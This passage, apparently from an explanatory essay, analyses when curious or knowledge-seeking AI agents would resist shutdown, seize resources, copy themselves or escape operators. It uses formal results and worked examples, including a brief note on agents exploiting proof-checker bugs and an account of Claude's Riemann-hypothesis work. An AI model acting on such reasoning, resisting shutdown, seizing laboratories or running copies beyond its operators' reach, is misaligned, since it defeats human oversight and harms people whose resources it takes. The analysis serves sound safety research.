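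In this example the agent protects itself only because a shutdown would deprive it of information. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* makes the stronger claim that curiosity itself can lead to power-seeking, even in an AI scientist that pursues truth only for its own sake. But its argument concerns agents that seek empowerment, which is different from information gain. In a maze it knows perfectly, an agent at a crossroads has more control over where it ends up than an agent in a dead end, but neither has anything to learn. A pure information-seeker would therefore not prefer the crossroads, and the argument applies to an AI scientist with a drive for control. The argument also assumes unlimited computing power and memory.

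### What reverses the result

A short horizon removes the incentive. If the agent counts only the next 10 days, doing nothing yields 8 bits and prevention yields 5. If prevention takes five days and the risk is 20%, prevention yields more only when the horizon is longer than 25 days.

The agent's choice also depends on whether its horizon moves. In Ring and Orseau's definition, the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead. Leike and Hutter use a finite lifetime, which may end on a fixed date. If the study ends on day 100, an agent that faces the same threat with 20 days left expects 16 bits from doing nothing and 15 from protecting itself, so it does nothing. An agent whose 100-day horizon moves forward every day would still expect 80 bits from doing nothing and 95 from protecting itself, so it would protect itself. Two equally curious systems could therefore respond to an off switch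 in opposite ways because their horizons are defined differently.

The agent may also accept destruction if it learns enough from it. Suppose it could run an experiment that yields 150 bits but destroys it immediately after. That is more than the 95 bits it would get from ordinary study, so if the opportunity exists only today, the agent takes it. If the experiment can wait, the agent learns more by protecting itself, studying until the last day and running the experiment then. In both cases, the agent must receive the result before it is destroyed, or the experiment adds nothing to its knowledge.

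LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a similar choice. An agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, but only if it modifies itself so that it can never choose an action again. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and does very badly if it was mistaken about the offer. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would also accept if the reward were information, because its score depends on the history it has observed, and nothing that happens later can make that history more probable. A designer who wanted the agent to keep and use its knowledge would have to add that to the goal.

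The objective might also count what anyone knows, not just what this agent knows. Suppose that after a shutdown another team would continue the study at the same speed. The world then gains 100 bits whether or not the operators use the switch, and the five days spent on prevention are wasted. If the other team works at half speed, a shutdown loses 50 bits, or 10 on average given the chance that it happens, and prevention is worthwhile. Prevention that takes five days is worthwhile only if the replacement works at less than three quarters of the agent's speed. An agent that believes it is much better than any replacement will therefore protect itself even with this objective.

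None of the formal knowledge-seeking agents has an objective of this kind. Their utility depends on their own observations and beliefs, so what people learn affects it only if the agents find out about it. A designer could try Hibbard's approach and define utility as how much people know, according to the agent's model of the world. The agent would then have to recognise people and their knowledge in a model it had learned itself, which is much harder than measuring the information in its own beliefs.

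The choice of zero on the utility scale can affect whether an agent protects itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents whose hypotheses allow for observations stopping. This counts as the agent's death and automatically has a value of zero. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids actions that lead to certain death. Shifting the scale so that every reward is negative makes death the best outcome, and the same agent then seeks it, even though adding a constant to all rewards normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour.

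Whether a knowledge-seeking agent avoids death can also depend on whether its utility is positive or negative. Expected information gain is never negative, so an information-seeking agent loses by dying as long as it has something to learn. But the utility in Ring and Orseau's definition is the negative of a probability, which is always below zero. If death is scored as zero, an agent with that utility would kill itself at the first opportunity. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem because observations in their model continue after the agent has lost its code. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately use this effect to make a system destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they warn that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

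### Exploration that destroys the explorer

The shutdown example suggests that curious agents should be cautious. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. It concerns reward-seeking agents that explore to find the best policy.

The property they studied is asymptotic optimality. An agent has it if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. The strong version requires this at every step in the long run, while the weak version requires it only on average over time. An agent that has fallen into a pit and can't get out still satisfies the property if it does as well as it can there.

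The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button ten times without success and never presses it again. Its experience is consistent with an environment in which the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. The guarantee has to hold in that environment too, and an agent that has given up on the button would not meet it. The agent must therefore press the button again, and by the same argument it can never stop for good. This applies to any course of action that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of survival is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500.

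The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. If one did, an agent could settle into it and stop exploring. The exact conclusion is that any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation. They reason that a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can nearly always destroy itself, and that losing this ability means losing most others. For the weak version of optimality, opportunities for destruction may still arise, but ever more rarely.

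As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in the same position would have to jump to find out.

Two of the agents that the theorem covers use curiosity to explore. BayesExp, which switches to seeking information whenever the expected gain is large enough, is weakly optimal. A later agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, is strongly optimal for common ways of discounting the future. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of either 1 or 0. There is a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start, a 25% chance that it begins to do so at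 some later, unknown time, and a 50% chance that it never does. If future rewards are discounted by 10% a step, trying the uncertain action once at the start and then keeping whichever action looks better has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls below 1%. The expected value of another attempt is then at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

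The researcher Wei Dai drew on this difference when commenting on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper. Dai asked why the conclusion wasn't simply that designers should aim for agents like AIXI, which maximise expected reward given their beliefs. The post's author replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, so it isn't guaranteed to balance learning and safety well. Another commenter objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to try everything. This is a fair limit on the theorem, which requires good performance in every computable environment, however strange. The post's author answered that an agent with more realistic uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

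### How an information-seeker can avoid traps

Orseau and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2013 paper that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is compatible with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which applies to agents that are certain to approach the maximum reward in every environment. The information-seeking agent has a different goal and is not guaranteed to do this.

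The proof doesn't apply to agents that seek information either. It relies on an imaginary environment in which one more attempt brings maximum reward forever. But an environment can't supply endless information to an agent whose prior has finite entropy, because the agent's initial uncertainty limits how much it can learn in total. The agent can therefore decide that a dangerous action isn't worth the risk and never try it.

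Its reasoning is the same as in the shutdown example. Suppose an unexplored passage offers 1 bit immediately but has a 10% chance of trapping the agent permanently in a place where it can learn nothing more. If the agent expects to gain another 95 bits elsewhere, the expected loss from entering is 9.5 bits, which outweighs the 1 bit gained, so it stays out. If only 5 bits remain elsewhere, the expected loss is half a bit, and it goes in. An information-seeking agent is therefore most careful when it has a lot left to learn, and would take more risks towards the end of its task.

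BayesExp, by contrast, explores in bursts of limited length. During a burst, it values only what it can learn before the burst ends, so it ignores later discoveries that a trap would prevent. This short horizon makes the agent reckless. A designer who shortens a system's horizon to stop it resisting shutdown may also make it more willing to run experiments that destroy it and whatever is nearby.

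An agent can also avoid only the traps it thinks might exist, and surviving can mislead it. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in whether each step carries a 10% risk of death. After it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 50% to about 11%. Even if the danger is real, the agent can never observe its own death, which is the event that would prove it. Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI eventually assigns almost no probability to dying on the path it is taking, however dangerous that path is. But if it has always stayed away from a cliff, it may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

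## What changes when knowledge requires physical action?

In the formal models, a knowledge-seeking agent chooses an action and receives an observation, and the same formulas apply to turning a page and building a particle accelerator. A real system needs equipment, energy and access, and how much it needs depends on the question it is trying to answer.

| What the answer requires | Example | What the system must control | Instrumental goals that follow |
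|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | Is a certain conjecture about prime numbers true? | Computers and electricity | More computing power, and time to use it |
| Existing records | Did an old drug trial find side effects? | Access to archives and databases | Permissions, money, influence over whoever holds the records |
| Passive observation | When will a certain star explode? | Sensors with a clear view | Surviving a long wait, adding sensors, removing interference |
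| Experiment | Does a new drug shrink tumours? | Laboratories, materials and test subjects | Equipment, raw materials, control over the subjects |
| Travel | Is there life under the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter? | Vehicles, fuel and remote equipment | Energy, factories, very long survival, perhaps self-replicating probes |

A system trying to answer a question about records may seek permission to access them rather than physical resources. If the owner of an archive keeps it closed, the system can pay for access, persuade the owner or break in. An objective that rewards only finding the answer does not distinguish between these methods.

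Observation usually doesn't harm the thing observed, because the observer has a reason to leave it undisturbed, but it can put the surroundings at risk. For example, city lights spoil a telescope's images, so a system whose only goal was to observe faint galaxies would have a reason to darken the city.

The scarce resource also changes from row to row. Faster computers speed up reasoning, but they can't make a tumour grow faster or reduce the distance to Europa.

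### Minsky's machine and the proof of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof would have to come from reasoning rather than observation or experiment.

In Minsky's thought experiment, the machine takes over the Earth's resources because it finds the available computers inadequate. In Bostrom's later version, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

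Whether Minsky's machine acquires more computers depends on how much it expects them to help and what it would have to give up to get them. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance of finding a proof with the computers it has, and a 60% chance with a thousand times as many. If a proof is worth 100 points, the extra computers are worth 55. The machine will then acquire them unless doing so means sacrificing at least 55 points of something else it values, and it values nothing else.

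Anthropic's AI model Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis a few months before it helped to find a proof. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased version in the summer to make a serious attempt. Claude instead raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, using techniques that Anthropic did not expect to lead to a proof. *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. The employee, Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself as subagents. They ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs, some of which tested ideas numerically on known zeros. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check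 that nobody had already published the result, so even this question required some access to records. The two sessions together produced 31 million tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right way to carry them over to the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann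 Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it had filled more than 250,000 pages.

The amount of computing the search used is not public. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, complained that Alpöge had not disclosed it and argued that an individual with an ordinary subscription could not have repeated the work. That may well be right, but the search was within the means of a company that was also serving its customers, so it used far less than the Earth's resources. Alpöge also expects others to shorten the argument massively, so the problem may require far fewer resources than the search used.

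Minsky's machine would therefore have been wrong about needing more computers. This offers limited reassurance, because people also overestimated the problem's difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as late as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. A planner that shared their view would have put a high value on extra computing power and sought more hardware, even though the power it needed already existed.

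The proof provides even less evidence about the choice. In the summer attempt, Claude stopped after 650 failures and continued because Sumner asked it to. A planner that cared only about the proof would have continued without being asked, so the attempt did not test Minsky's claim.

The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the proof as a different kind of warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Williams thinks this could be totally wrong, and that the necessary kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. They disagree partly about how easily a system can test its ideas. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports that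 the fastest program checked the entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, running 64 threads at once. Testing a cancer drug takes much longer and requires things other than computers.

### Laboratories and test subjects

In Soares's example, a system designed to cure cancer kidnaps test subjects or multiplies laboratories. Almost everyone shares its aim, and hurting people is not part of that aim. The system needs test subjects and laboratories to find a cure, and its objective doesn't specify how to obtain them.

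A knowledge-seeking system would want many patients for its trials because small differences between treatments are hard to detect. Suppose the standard treatment puts 20% of patients into remission and a new one puts 25% into remission. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 1,090 patients in each group. If the new treatment reaches only 22.5%, the trial needs about 4,200 in each group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients, however clever the researcher is. A better planner would waste fewer trials by choosing more promising drugs, but chance variation between patients would remain.

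Time is the other constraint. If a trial has to run for five years, completing a hundred in that time means running them side by side, which takes a hundred times the staff, beds and equipment. An experimenting system that needs results quickly therefore has a steady reason to expand, whereas a reasoning system might find a shortcut that makes a thousand computers unnecessary.

A knowledge-seeking agent in the strict sense would also run experiments, but unlike Soares's system, it would not prefer medically useful ones. If it could gain more bits of information per day from soil samples than from patients, it would buy equipment for collecting soil. Both systems would have a similar incentive to expand, but they would acquire different resources.

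### Regions, resources and indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their mathematical model to test a common reply to such stories, that a powerful system with no interest in people would leave them alone.

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources determine which actions are available, and the actions can use up resources or produce new ones. "Resources" covers energy and matter, but also technology. The agent decides when to stop, and its utility is then the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region:

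*U*(*s*) = Σᵢ *U*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ).

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in. It then acts there only for the resources.

A plan for gaining resources in a region is a "cheap lunch" if it never leaves the agent with fewer resources, though it may need some to get started. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is too strict to cover this example, because it requires every step to return what it used, and the step of making a panel does not.

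They prove three theorems about such plans. First, if the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there would not interfere with its best plan, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. Second, if the resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then all its best plans take resources from the region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Such an agent still takes resources whenever the improvement elsewhere is greater than Δ, the largest difference that the region's state can make to its utility.

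Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe of bits, which can be pictured as a research station and a forest. The station has four experiments, each of which takes one unit of energy to run and is worth 1 point once completed. The forest has four trees, each of which yields one unit of energy when burnt. The agent starts with no energy. It can also get a unit by scrapping the apparatus for one of its experiments, but it can then never run that experiment.

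If the agent leaves the forest alone, it has to scrap two experiments to run the other two, and gets 2 points. If it burns all four trees, it can run all four experiments and gets 4 points. Because it is indifferent to the forest, it burns every tree.

Now suppose the agent values each standing tree at 0.4 points. Leaving all four trees standing is worth 2 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.6 points, burning two to complete three experiments is worth 3 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.8, and burning all four is still worth 4, so the agent burns the whole forest. If each tree is worth 0.6 points, the same options are worth 4.4, 4.2 and 4 points, so the agent leaves the forest alone. The threshold is half a point per tree, since the agent has to burn two trees to complete one more experiment.

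An agent that values a region may still change it. In the original toy universe, each bit is 0, 1 or burnt, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. An agent that values a region will turn nearly all its 0s into 1s or burn them for energy, even if people live there and depend on a particular pattern of 0s and 1s. By the same reasoning, an agent that values standing trees would plant trees over the meadows.

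The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that powerful systems would have no reason to compete with people because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that this abundance is not enough to keep an agent from taking Earth's resources too. Each square metre of land on Earth receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Even after taking everything in the asteroid belt, an agent would leave this energy alone only if collecting it used more resources than it provided.

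The example of the station and the forest shows when each side is right. If we add a third region, a desert with a hundred units of free energy, the agent can run its four experiments without touching the forest, so the condition for the second theorem fails. The first theorem still holds, and burning the trees remains one of several equally good plans, but the agent has no reason to prefer it. If the station had a thousand experiments to run instead of four, the agent would use up the desert and then burn the forest. Tipler's argument therefore works only for goals that a limited amount of resources can satisfy.

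Another reply, from the researcher Mark Waser, is that cooperation and trade are instrumental goals too. This is true in the model as long as the agent gains more by trading than by taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to assume this about a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares readily admit that their theorems are simple, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. In the model, the agent knows exactly what each action will do. It also acts in every region at every step, so burning the forest takes no time away from the experiments, whereas real expansion takes attention and invites resistance. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so smoke from the forest never reaches the laboratory. The theorems also establish only that the agent takes some resources from a region, while the stronger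 result that it strips the region bare is for the toy universe.

A strict knowledge-seeker is also indifferent less often than the model suggests. It can study the forest, so it has a reason to spare the forest until it has learned what it can.

### Why certainty has no natural end

It is easier to tell whether a goal can always use more resources when the goal is a number of experiments than when the goal is to be certain.

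Suppose a system has found that a drug works, with a 10% chance that the finding is wrong. It can repeat the experiment, which always confirms a correct finding but also confirms a wrong one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of error falls to about 1.1% after one confirmation, 0.11% after two and 0.011% after three, but never reaches zero. The expected information gain of each repeat falls from 0.39 bits to 0.075 and then to 0.011, but it stays positive, so a system with no other use for its resources will always prefer one more repeat to none.

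A curious agent with many open questions wouldn't keep repeating the same check. Once another repeat would yield only 0.011 bits, the agent could learn more from almost any new question, so it would switch to one. Endless checking is most dangerous in a system that has to be certain about one thing.

Repeated experiments can also share a flaw. If the same contaminated chemical would skew every result in the same way, the system needs a new supplier or a second laboratory rather than another repeat. Trying to remove the last bit of doubt therefore requires new kinds of equipment as well as more of the old.

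The checks on the Riemann proof followed this pattern closely. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the steps. Dozens of people compiled the code, to guard against an error on any one machine. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the real Riemann hypothesis and not a similar statement. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland's checks were run with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A determined skeptic might object that this was too close to the source, but others had repeated the work independently.

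A checker can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who wrote the fastest checker, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs earlier in the year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the work, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless someone told it to. There are now 36 Lean checkers. Breitner's comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Proving that set theory is sound would require further assumptions.

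The communities declared full confidence one day after the release. They could have continued, but they judged the remaining doubt negligible and had other things to do. A planner whose only goal is certainty has no other goals to turn to, so its designers have to specify when it should stop.

#### A confidence threshold

The simplest limit is to let the system stop once it is, say, 99.9% sure. In the drug example, it would stop after three confirmations. But the threshold has to be reachable. If there is a 0.2% chance that a shared flaw makes every repeat agree with a wrong answer, repeats alone will never make the system 99.9% sure. It will then keep looking for new ways to check, just as if it had no threshold.

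A threshold also removes the pressure towards extreme plans without ruling them out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the economist Herbert Simon's proposal for agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Such an agent doesn't need to take over a laboratory if it can reach 99.9% without one. But taking over the laboratory would also be good enough, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, powerful agent to do the job would be too.

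#### A deadline

Suppose a laboratory completes one experiment a day, and the system could spend the first 20 days building a second laboratory instead of running experiments. With *T* days, the system completes 2(*T* − 20) experiments if it builds and *T* if it doesn't, so building is worthwhile only if it has more than 40 days. A 30-day deadline removes the incentive, since the system would complete 20 experiments instead of 30 if it built the second laboratory.

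The deadline does not discourage faster methods. If the system could seize somebody else's laboratory in one day, it would complete 2 × 29 = 58 experiments in the same 30 days. Deadlines discourage slow investment, which people have time to notice and stop, and make quick seizures relatively more attractive.

#### A budget

A budget is the most direct of the limits because it restricts the resources themselves, but its effect depends heavily on what it counts. A limit on net consumption permits any action that gains at least as many resources as it uses. A limit on money doesn't cover a laboratory that the system has seized. To work as intended, the budget would have to cover everything the system uses or causes others to use, and the system would have to be unable to alter the accounts.

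Even a reasonable limit on computation can stop a system before it reaches an answer. Sutherland ran one checker that stops after a fixed number of steps. It accepted 175,182 of the proof's 175,187 modules and reached its limit on the other five, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The checker was not pursuing a goal, so a person had to decide whether to raise the limit. A planner with the goal of verifying every module would have had a reason to raise the limit itself or to persuade Sutherland to do it.

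The limits can partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A budget ends the search when the system can't reach its threshold, and a threshold stops the system from using up a large budget merely because it is available. But none of the limits penalizes the system for seizing a laboratory. That requires an objective that gives weight to what happens in the regions the resources come from, and the forest survived only when that weight was high enough.

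## Would a goal-directed system copy itself?

Omohundro argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system with the goals of surviving and getting more done could advance both by copying itself. Losing one copy matters less if many are running, and spreading them over several places protects against local damage. Depending on how the designers formulated the goal, the copies may also achieve more together than one system could. A system might instead build "proxy agents", which promote the same goal without being copies.

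Omohundro adds that each copy would usually still protect itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. How much more certain it has to be depends on the case. In the earlier shutdown example, an agent that cared about what anyone learned had reason to spend five days on precautions only if its replacement would do less than three quarters as well. If the replacement is a copy that is ready to take over the agent's equipment, and the agent gives it at least a 75% chance of carrying on faithfully, the precautions aren't worth the time. An agent only slightly more certain of itself than of the copy would therefore have no reason to resist.

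### How much protection copies give

If each of three copies has an independent 10% chance of failing during a study, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Identical copies rarely fail independently, though, because they share every weakness of the original. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw destroys all of them, such as a bug triggered by a certain date. The chance of losing all *n* copies is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

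| Copies running, including the original | Chance of losing all, independent failures only | Chance of losing all, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.095% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0095% |

The second copy removes most of the risk that copying can remove, and no number of copies brings the risk below 5%. A helper of a different design can lower it further. If the helper has a 20% chance of failing but doesn't share the original's flaw, the chance of losing both is 14.5% × 20%, or 2.9%, even though the helper is less reliable than a copy. A planner that accounts for shared flaws therefore has a reason to build something unlike itself.

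Copying itself can reduce a system's risk of losing everything without improving its expected result. Suppose a system could learn 100 bits with its computer but has a 10% chance of failing before it learns anything, so its expected gain is 90 bits. If it divides the computer between two copies that could learn 50 bits each, the expected gain is 45 bits per copy, or 90 in total. The chance of learning nothing falls from 10% to 1%, but a planner that maximises expected information is indifferent to that. The extra safety becomes valuable if a surviving copy can take over a failed copy's equipment or rebuild it, because the survivor can then also learn what the failed copy would have learned.

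### What a knowledge-seeker could gain

One observer can't be in two places at once. If one of ten volcanoes is going to erupt on an unknown day, an observer camped at one of them, however clever, has a 10% chance of seeing the eruption up close, while ten observers, one at each volcano, are certain to see it.

Ten cameras connected to a single system might work just as well as ten copies. A copy is more useful than a camera when the observer is so far away that it has to make decisions on the spot. A radio signal takes more than half an hour to reach Europa and about six years to reach Barnard's star, one of the nearest stars to the Sun. A lander near Barnard's star that asked Earth for instructions would wait about twelve years for an answer.

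Copies can also run experiments in parallel, which helps most when each experiment takes a fixed amount of time. Claude's subagents worked in parallel on the Riemann hypothesis, but they were helpers on one job rather than independent copies.

The last reason is to keep records safe. Omohundro expects systems to store their data redundantly, with error detection, and in several places. This matters to a knowledge-seeker if old findings help it make new ones, or if its designers gave it the goal of keeping its knowledge as well as acquiring it. But a system can protect its records by copying only the data, without copying itself.

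### What copies cost

Copies that share a computer each get less computing power, and they may waste it on duplicate work. Two copies with the same beliefs will pick the same experiment as the most informative one. If the experiment is perfectly reliable, repeating it adds no information. If it is right only 90% of the time, like the unreliable test in the earlier table, the first result provides 0.53 bits and an independent repeat adds 0.21. The copies have to divide up the work, and coordinating takes time away from research.

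A copy starts with the original's goal but may not keep it. If each act of copying has a 1% chance of altering the goal, the last in a chain of 37 copies has about a 69% chance of still having the original one. Error checking can make digital copying almost perfect, so most changes would probably come later, as the copies learn and modify themselves. Copies that keep the same goal can still come to pursue different things. If one knowledge-seeking copy spends a year studying volcanoes and another spends it under the ice, the second would then learn much more from visiting a volcano than the first.

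Copies may then become rivals. Knowledge-seekers have less to fight over than most agents because they can share findings without losing anything. But two of them can't both decide where to point the same telescope, and they need the same energy. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) includes the claim that if someone mistakenly clones a self-interested agent, neither of the resulting agents can perfectly control the other. A single agent can also become several without anyone copying it on purpose, if its parts run identical code and lose contact with one another.

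### When copying beats the alternatives

A backup is a stored copy that isn't running. Suppose the system from the earlier example learns 1 bit a day for 100 days and has a 10% chance of failing at the start. If making a backup takes one day and restarting from it takes five, the system's expected total is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 94 = 98.5 bits, compared with 90 without a backup. The backup uses almost no resources and can't become a rival. However, someone or something has to restart it, and an operator who switched the system off deliberately won't. Backups are therefore the better protection against accidents, but to escape its operators, a system would need a copy that was already running or that something outside their control would start.

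Simple helpers, such as cameras and programs without goals, need few resources and don't compete with the system, but they handle surprises badly. The system could also use extra computers to make itself larger. If two computers let one system learn twice as much, its expected information gain is the same as that of two copies, and it doesn't have to divide the work with a rival. Much of the apparent benefit of copying therefore comes from having a second computer. Copying adds a further benefit when one system can't use all the equipment effectively because it is too far away or there is too much to manage.

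Copying also takes time. Suppose the system has *T* days and spends *c* of them making a copy and finding a machine for it. Afterwards, the copy learns as fast as the original, but only a fraction *q* of its findings are new. The two then learn (*T* − *c*)(1 + *q*) bits, compared with *T* for the original alone, so copying pays only if

*T* > *c*(1 + *q*)/*q*.

If making the copy takes 20 days and all its findings are new, the threshold is 40 days, as it was for the second laboratory. It rises to 60 days if half are new, and to 220 days if only a tenth are.

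Passing this test isn't enough, because the same resources might be better used another way. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is that a system should divide its resources so that a little more would add the same expected utility in any use. Copying is therefore worthwhile when another copy, after subtracting the expected losses from duplication, drift and rivalry, adds more to the goal than the same resources would add as a backup, a helper or a larger system. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for self-preservation, which often requires only that the system has something left to do.

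### Which future counts as the agent's own

These calculations assume that a copy's discoveries are as valuable as the original's. But a formal knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on its own observations, and once it has copies, it's no longer obvious which observations are its own.

Orseau modelled this problem with the multi-slot framework, which he presented in two papers in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). A slot is anywhere an agent can run, such as a computer or a robot body. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the environment copies agents into other slots or deletes them, and the agents that remain receive observations. An agent doesn't know which slot it is in. Orseau also assumed that agents can't affect one another, because predicting how such agents behave when they interact was an unsolved problem.

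In the usual model, an agent has one stream of future observations for any given course of events, so "its" future needs no definition. When an agent can copy itself, its future could be defined in many ways. The agent could count whatever happens in its present slot, what all its copies observe, what only the first copy observes, or what happens to every agent with which it shares an ancestor. Orseau also lists the observations of every agent that has ever performed a certain sequence of actions.

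He studied two of the more natural choices in detail. A copy-centred agent averages rewards over all its copies. Adding the rewards up would be simpler, but the sum may be infinite. For example, if the number of copies doubles at each step and discounting multiplies the value of rewards by 0.9, the total weight grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. A slot-centred agent counts only what happens in one slot.

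Orseau then offered the agents a choice. They could stay where they were and receive a reward of *R*′, or move to another slot and receive *R*, leaving no copy behind. A copy-centred agent that knows how the environment works moves whenever *R* is larger than *R*′. A slot-centred agent never moves, however large *R* is, as long as staying brings any reward.

The second offer involves a copy. One copy appears in a new slot and receives *R*, while the other remains in the old slot, receives nothing, and disappears a step later. Let *γ* be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Always refusing is worth *R*′/(1 − *γ*). If *V* is the value of always accepting, then the average over the two copies gives *V* = ½ × 0 + ½(*R* + *γV*), so *V* = *R*/(2 − *γ*). The copy-centred agent therefore accepts only if

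*R* > *R*′(2 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*).

With a discount factor of 0.9, *R* has to be more than 11 times *R*′, and with 0.99, more than 101 times. These thresholds result from the short existence of one unrewarded copy, which halves the weight of everything that happens to the other. The slot-centred agent refuses this offer too.

Averaging also undermines both of Omohundro's reasons for copying. Three copies that each learn 1 bit a day average 1 bit a day, the same as a single agent. If each has a 10% chance of failing, the expected average is 0.9 bits, again the same as a single agent, because Orseau's formula does not transfer a failed copy's weight to the survivors. An agent that added up its copies' discoveries would value both the extra work and the protection. A slot-centred agent would value copies only as assistants that reported back to it, which is not possible in Orseau's model.

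AIXI, which has no concept of slots, accepts both offers once it has enough experience and *R* is larger than *R*′. It never expects to be the copy that disappears. The slides of Orseau's talk *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014) explain why with the example of a sleeper whom a machine duplicates every night. One copy wakes in a blue room and receives $100,000, and the other wakes in a red room and dies painlessly. After 1,000 such nights, any survivor remembers only blue rooms, so someone who learned from experience alone would expect another blue room the next morning.

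Experience can also shape a slot-centred agent's view of its own identity. Orseau considered an agent that has to learn which slots the environment copies it to, and that gets equal reward for accepting or refusing copying. If it is forced to do either for long enough, it keeps doing so when it is free to choose. It acts as though it has always been in the slot it values, so it treats changing its behaviour as risky.

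The goal of gaining knowledge therefore doesn't determine whether an agent wants copies of itself. The designers also have to specify whose knowledge counts and how to combine it. *The Artificial Self* reports that AI models generally prefer coherent identities but that different models tend towards different ones, so current systems don't share an obvious default. AIs are also difficult to count because, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a "single" AI agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. This makes it hard for the law to establish which AI caused a given harm.

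### Machines that build themselves

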